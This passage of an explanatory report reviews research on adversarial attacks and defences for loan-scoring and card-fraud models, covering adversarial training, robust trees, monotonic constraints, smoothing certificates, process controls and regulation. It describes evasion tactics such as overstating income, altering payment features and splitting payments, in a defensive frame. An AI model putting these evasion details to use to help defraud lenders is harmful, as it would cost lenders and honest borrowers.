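Niewzwaag and colleagues tested this on about 396,000 Lending Club loans. They used logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, a type of neural network best known from language models. The attacks could change only income, debt relative to income, card balance, the share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode. They used two gradient attacks (the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent), DeepFool and random errors. They trained each defended model on data in which a fifth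 of the records had been attacked.

The table gives the ROC AUC for logistic regression. The two gradient attacks share a column because their results were identical, as the theory predicts for a weighted sum.

| Training data | No attack | Gradient attacks | DeepFool | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| With fast gradient sign method | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
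| With DeepFool | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.858 |
| With random errors | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| With a mixture of attacks | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |

Training on one gradient attack protected the model against the other, and partly against DeepFool, but all three types of model then performed slightly worse under random errors. Even training on random errors raised the score under such errors by only 0.002 for logistic regression and by 0.015 to 0.018 for the other two. A likely reason is that a random error can erase the true figure, and the model cannot learn to recover it.

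The pattern was the same on loans from Prosper, another US lender. But the gradient attacks were allowed to make large changes, up to a tenth of the range between a feature's lowest and highest values. If the highest income in the data were $250,000, an applicant could add almost $25,000, compared with a median income of $64,000.

The score of 0.904 without an attack is also surprisingly high, because FraudBench's neural network ranked loans from the same lender only modestly better than chance. Some field in this smaller set, perhaps the postcode, may reveal the outcome more clearly than a real application would. If so, both the attacks and the defences could have different effects at a real lender.

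### A score that rises under attack

The transformer had a ROC AUC of 0.905 on unaltered loans after ordinary training. After training on loans altered with the fast gradient sign method, it scored 0.901 on unaltered loans and 0.980 under attack. The higher score under attack is a sign that the attack was weak. An applicant can always leave her application unaltered, so the strongest possible attack can't make defaulters easier to catch than no attack.

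The defended transformer flagged 68.4 per cent of defaulters whose records were unaltered and 94.4 per cent of those whose records the attack had altered. The attack would therefore have reduced a defaulter's chance of a loan from 31.6 to 5.6 per cent.

Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifted the features by a fixed amount, which the model learned to recognise. The share of good borrowers approved was the same with and without the attack, which suggests that only defaulters' records were altered. If so, any sign of alteration was enough to identify a defaulter. At a real lender, some people who will repay also round up their incomes, which would make signs of alteration less informative.

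An attacker who knew about the defence could vary the size of the changes or make smaller ones. The DeepFool attack gives some idea of the possible effect, as the same transformer identified only 64.6 per cent of defaulters under it. Training on a mixture of attacks raised this to 75.6 per cent, close to the ordinary model's rate with no attack. However, the mixture included DeepFool, so the test doesn't show how well the model would perform under an attack that wasn't used in training.

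A defence can also raise accuracy while reducing the lender's profit. On unaltered loans, training on inputs altered with the fast gradient sign method raised the transformer's accuracy from 82.4 to 84.6 per cent but cut the share of defaulters it caught from 75.9 to 68.4 per cent. Under the earlier assumptions of a $6,000 loss on each bad loan and a $600 profit on each good one, the lender's profit on 5,000 applicants would fall from $570,000 to $230,400. The ROC AUC barely changed, so the lender could probably recover most of the lost profit by moving the threshold.

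### Feedzai's trial on card payments

Many of the features used by fraud detectors are calculated values that a criminal can influence but not set, such as the number of payments made with a card in the past 24 hours. An attack that directly changes this number from 5 to 12 may require a payment history that the criminal could not create.

In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) altered the original payment and worked out how the features calculated from it would change. Most of them worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. Suppose a card has spent $1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of $100. If the criminal cuts that payment to $50, the hourly total becomes $1,150. If he switches to another stolen card, the count of recent payments on the card goes back to 1. Changing the time of a payment affects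 many totals at once, so the team trained separate models to estimate those effects.

Each type of change had a cost in points, chosen after interviews with fraud experts.

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

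With a budget of 30 points, an attacker could alter the amount and the location but couldn't change cards. The full budget of 100 points was enough to make every possible change to the maximum extent.

The data, from a payment network, included about 34 million online payments, 1.2 per cent of them fraudulent. Melo and colleagues trained boosted trees on ten weeks of payments, adjusted them on the next four, and tested them on the following six. They measured the average share of frauds caught while the detector wrongly flagged no more than 1 per cent of genuine payments. The undefended model scored 0.42 without an attack.

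Under moderate attacks, the undefended model lost about 30 per cent of its performance, and under the most aggressive ones it did no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but the defended models did 4 to 7 per cent worse on ordinary payments, which would lower a score of 0.42 to about 0.39 or 0.40.

Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how many criminals adapt. Suppose the defended model performs equally well on altered and unaltered frauds, an assumption that favours it. If it performs 7 per cent worse than the undefended model on unaltered frauds, and alteration reduces the undefended model's performance by 30 per cent, the defence improves overall performance only when at least 23 per cent of frauds are altered. If the defended model performs only 4 per cent worse, the threshold is 13 per cent. Aggressive attacks would lower both thresholds,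 because the undefended model's performance would fall much further.

This test avoids the problem with the transformer's 0.980 because the search never accepted a change that made a fraud easier to detect, so a model's score under attack could not exceed its score without an attack. Melo and colleagues also ran a new attack against each defended model. But they used the same kind of search for training and testing, and they call their point costs illustrative. For future work, they suggest a harder test in which a model is trained on data from before a known change in criminals' methods and tested on data from after it.

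### Decision trees that allow for cheating

A bank can allow for cheating when it chooses a decision tree's cut-offs. In an invented example, a cut-off at an income of £30,000 misclassifies 10 of 200 past applicants and one at £33,000 misclassifies 14, so ordinary training picks £30,000. But 12 correctly classified defaulters earn up to £2,000 less than the £30,000 cut-off, while only three earn up to £2,000 less than the £33,000 one. If applicants can overstate their income by £2,000, the errors rise to 22 at £30,000 and 17 at £33,000, which makes £33,000 the better choice.

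In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Chen, Zhang and colleagues developed a training method based on this idea. The method approximates the worst case for each possible cut-off, because finding it exactly would take exponential time. They report that the method made trees, including XGBoost models, substantially more robust on real data sets.

Later methods give the user more control. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), which uses card fraud as an example, adds a setting that balances accuracy on ordinary customers against robustness to attackers. Another method, TREANT, lets the user write rules describing what an attacker can do, according to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021). TREANT takes longer to train but seems better suited to a loan file, where an applicant can raise her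 stated income but can't edit the credit bureau's record.

Trees trained in the ordinary way can also be robust if attackers can't reach the features that matter. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested this on network intrusion detectors by solving the evasion problem exactly. For at least 99.3 per cent of the malicious traffic tested against XGBoost, no allowed change could evade the detector, even at the larger of two limits. A neural network in the same study caught only 7.1 to 31.5 per cent under one attack. This is probably because the trees rely heavily on features the attacker was not allowed to change, though the researchers did not verify this. Verifying information in a loan application could have a similar effect.

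### Scores that move in one direction

A monotonic constraint forces a score to move in only one direction as a feature increases. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) defines it for credit scoring as

f(x_α, x_¬α) ≤ f(x′_α, x_¬α) whenever x_α ≤ x′_α

Here x_α lists the constrained features and x_¬α lists the others, which stay the same. If f is the risk of default and the constrained feature is the number of late payments, an extra late payment can never make an applicant look safer.

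This is useful when an attacker can add to an input but not remove anything from it. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) explains that, with suitable constraints, adding content to a malicious file can only make it look more suspicious. A bank could use the same idea against customers who add purchases to their history, but it would have to decide which types of purchase indicate more risk.

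Monotonic constraints can prevent an applicant from reducing her predicted risk by reporting a lower income, but they do not stop her from overstating it. If a higher income can only lower the predicted risk, she knows which way to lie and that the lie will never raise her predicted risk.

Monotonicity constraints need not reduce accuracy much. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) used records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan and found only a tiny effect on accuracy in models with two features. It did not test resistance to attack. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) points out that nobody had systematically measured how much constraining a feature in the wrong direction damages credit models.

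Building monotonicity into a model is easier than checking for it afterwards. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking whether an arbitrary trained network is monotonic is as hard as certifying its robustness.

### A guaranteed margin

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can flip a particular decision. Randomised smoothing, described earlier as a remedy for backdoors, can provide one. If each numerical feature moves at random by up to λ in either direction, and a share p of the altered copies receives the most common answer, the guaranteed margin is

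R = 2λ(p − 1/2)

Suppose λ is 0.5 standard deviations and 90 per cent of the copies of an application are refused. The margin is then 0.4 standard deviations. If incomes have a standard deviation of £20,000, an applicant who changes only her income must overstate it by at least £8,000 to have any chance of reversing the refusal. If only 55 per cent of the copies are refused, the margin is £1,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for applicants near the threshold, who have the most to gain from a small overstatement.

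For most models, software has to estimate p, typically from 100,000 altered copies of each record, so the resulting certificate has a small chance of being wrong. In *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) calculate p exactly for models made of decision stumps, which are trees with a single cut-off. Each stump uses one feature, so the software can work out each feature's effect separately and then combine the effects. This took about 1.2 seconds for around 2,000 images.

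Their method also covers categorical fields. If an attacker can change two of them, for example, it finds the two changes that would move the score furthest and accounts for both. Horváth and colleagues report certifying up to four times as many correct decisions as earlier methods on established benchmarks.

To get this guarantee, a bank would have to use a less flexible model. A model made only of stumps adds up separate effects, so it can't learn that a large loan is risky mainly for people with low incomes. The certificate also doesn't cover larger lies, and a decision with a wide margin can still be wrong.

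### When a sturdier model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies can deal with attacks more cheaply by changing the process around the model. They support this with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of cases that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other cases. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

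z = p × A

If a model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks occur in 1 per cent of cases, z is 0.95 percentage points. A robust model is then worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05 per cent accurate, before counting the cost of building it.

The answer changes if attacks cost more than ordinary errors, as they often do in lending. A borrower who meant to repay may return some of the money, while a criminal may have moved all of it abroad. If c_a is the cost of a successful attack and c_n that of an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

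z = c_a·p·A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p)

When an attack costs ten times as much, z rises to 8.7 percentage points, so a robust model would break even with accuracy as low as 86.3 per cent. Despite their paper's title, Raff and colleagues accept that unequal costs can justify a robust model, and they name banks among the organisations for which robustness should be a primary concern.

They also stress that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. This matters for large neural networks but much less for the small models that score many loans.

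A bank needs an estimate of p to use these formulas. Raff and colleagues suggest thoroughly checking a random sample of decisions. If a lender investigated 300 random applications and found no manipulation, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of applications were manipulated, provided the investigation would have exposed every case.

### Changing the process

Raff and colleagues' general advice includes adding barriers before a model makes a prediction, writing extra rules by hand and retraining often enough for attacks to go out of date. For a bank, the most obvious barrier is verifying income. A false figure is useless if the lender takes the real one from a payroll record, and Garmaise's results on unverified assets suggest that lies do most damage when lenders don't verify what applicants report.

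In the earlier loan example, the gradient attack cost the lender up to $648,000. Verifying all 5,000 applicants at an assumed $20 each would cost $100,000. If the checks stopped every attack, they would recover their cost if about 15 per cent of defaulters cheated. The lender would also avoid the loss of accuracy on unaltered applications that adversarial training can cause. However, a forged payslip can pass a weak check, and self-employed applicants may have no reliable record to verify.

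Limiting attempts stops attackers who need many outputs from the model, but not those whose voice clone works the first time or who develop their attack on a substitute model. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards shows why a lender has to count attempts across related accounts.

A second log-in factor helps most when a criminal must steal it separately from defeating the first. Suppose a cloned voice passes 69 per cent of the time, as plain clones did against Amazon's Voice ID, and the criminal has a 5 per cent chance of controlling the customer's phone. If the two are independent, he gets in about 3.5 per cent of the time. If he already controls the phone, the second factor adds no protection and he gets in 69 per cent of the time.

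A new customer has no log-in to add a factor to. This gap is serious, as the second Hong Kong group showed by opening accounts. Raff and colleagues consider a similar weakness in the Shanghai tax fraud. They suggest registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. A bank could do the same, but it would lose much of the convenience of opening accounts by phone.

### Slowing payments and keeping records

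Jagtiani and colleagues recommend slowing risky payments so that employees have time to intervene. One of their proposed rules requires a call to a number already on file before any payment above $500,000. They estimate that calling back adds about three minutes to a suspicious transaction, and that some legitimate large payments could take 15 to 20 minutes. They also expect fraud departments' costs to rise by 10 to 15 per cent in the first six to 12 months.

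Their field evidence is thin. They cite UK figures for fraud in which criminals trick customers into making payments. Cases fell by 20 per cent in 2024 but losses fell by only 2 per cent, so the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth. These figures can't separate the effect of delays from that of other measures, and most such cases involve deceiving a customer, not a model.

If the fraud detector chooses which payments to delay, a criminal who gets a payment past the detector also escapes the delay. A fixed rule, such as holding every large payment to a new recipient, avoids this problem, although the criminal may split the money into smaller payments. Jagtiani and colleagues also suggest sending a case to a person when models disagree about it. This could catch an attack that fools only one model, but models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

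The cheapest control may be to log every score that a loan officer requests. Berg and colleagues could detect officers' repeated attempts because the bank had kept such records. Without altering the model, a lender could go further by saving the first figures entered, requiring a reason for each change and reviewing applications that cross the threshold after several attempts. The log would miss an officer who worked out figures that would pass before entering any.

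Records also help against poisoning. Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a digital signature to each training example and its label, so that later tampering becomes visible. The signature would not reveal a false label that a dishonest analyst entered before the example was signed.

Raff and colleagues' argument is strongest for loans, where a lender usually has time to check the facts and the amount at stake justifies the expense. It is weaker for card payments, because a bank can't telephone a million customers a day, and the customer may have left the shop by the time it has verified a small payment. Most card payments therefore depend on the model alone, which makes training like Feedzai's more attractive for them.

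### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. Niewzwaag and colleagues note that this brings duties on documentation, explanation and human oversight. The high-risk category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, as well as biometric checks whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The Act's robustness requirements therefore apply to a loan model but generally not to a card-fraud detector or a face log-in, even though most of the criminal cases described earlier targeted face checks. Other EU rules on banks' computer security and payments still apply to the excluded systems.

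Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, its protections must include measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy under attack, a perturbation budget or a maximum attack success rate.

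These duties were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027. It is unclear how far they cover ordinary lies. Article 15 refers to unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That clearly describes a criminal who computes an adversarial example, but perhaps not an applicant who enters a false income on a form the lender asked her to complete.

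Elsewhere, banks mostly work under guidance on model risk, which supervisors can change without a new law. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks in SR 11-7, issued in 2011, to show that their models were robust and stable and to test them over a range of inputs. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out principles in SS1/23, which took effect in 2024 and covers model development, independent validation and ways to limit the harm when a model performs badly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore described good practice for managing AI models in a 2024 paper and proposed broader guidelines in 2025. None of these documents sets a numerical pass mark for resistance to adversarial examples.

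NIST's numerical limits for identity checks don't cover banks' loan or fraud models.

A rule that requires those models to reach a certain score would also have to specify the attack, since FraudBench showed that a model can look safe under one attack and fail under another. The transformer that scored 0.980 would pass almost any test based on the attack it was trained on, and a lender could truthfully report that score even if applicants could still get loans by using a different attack.
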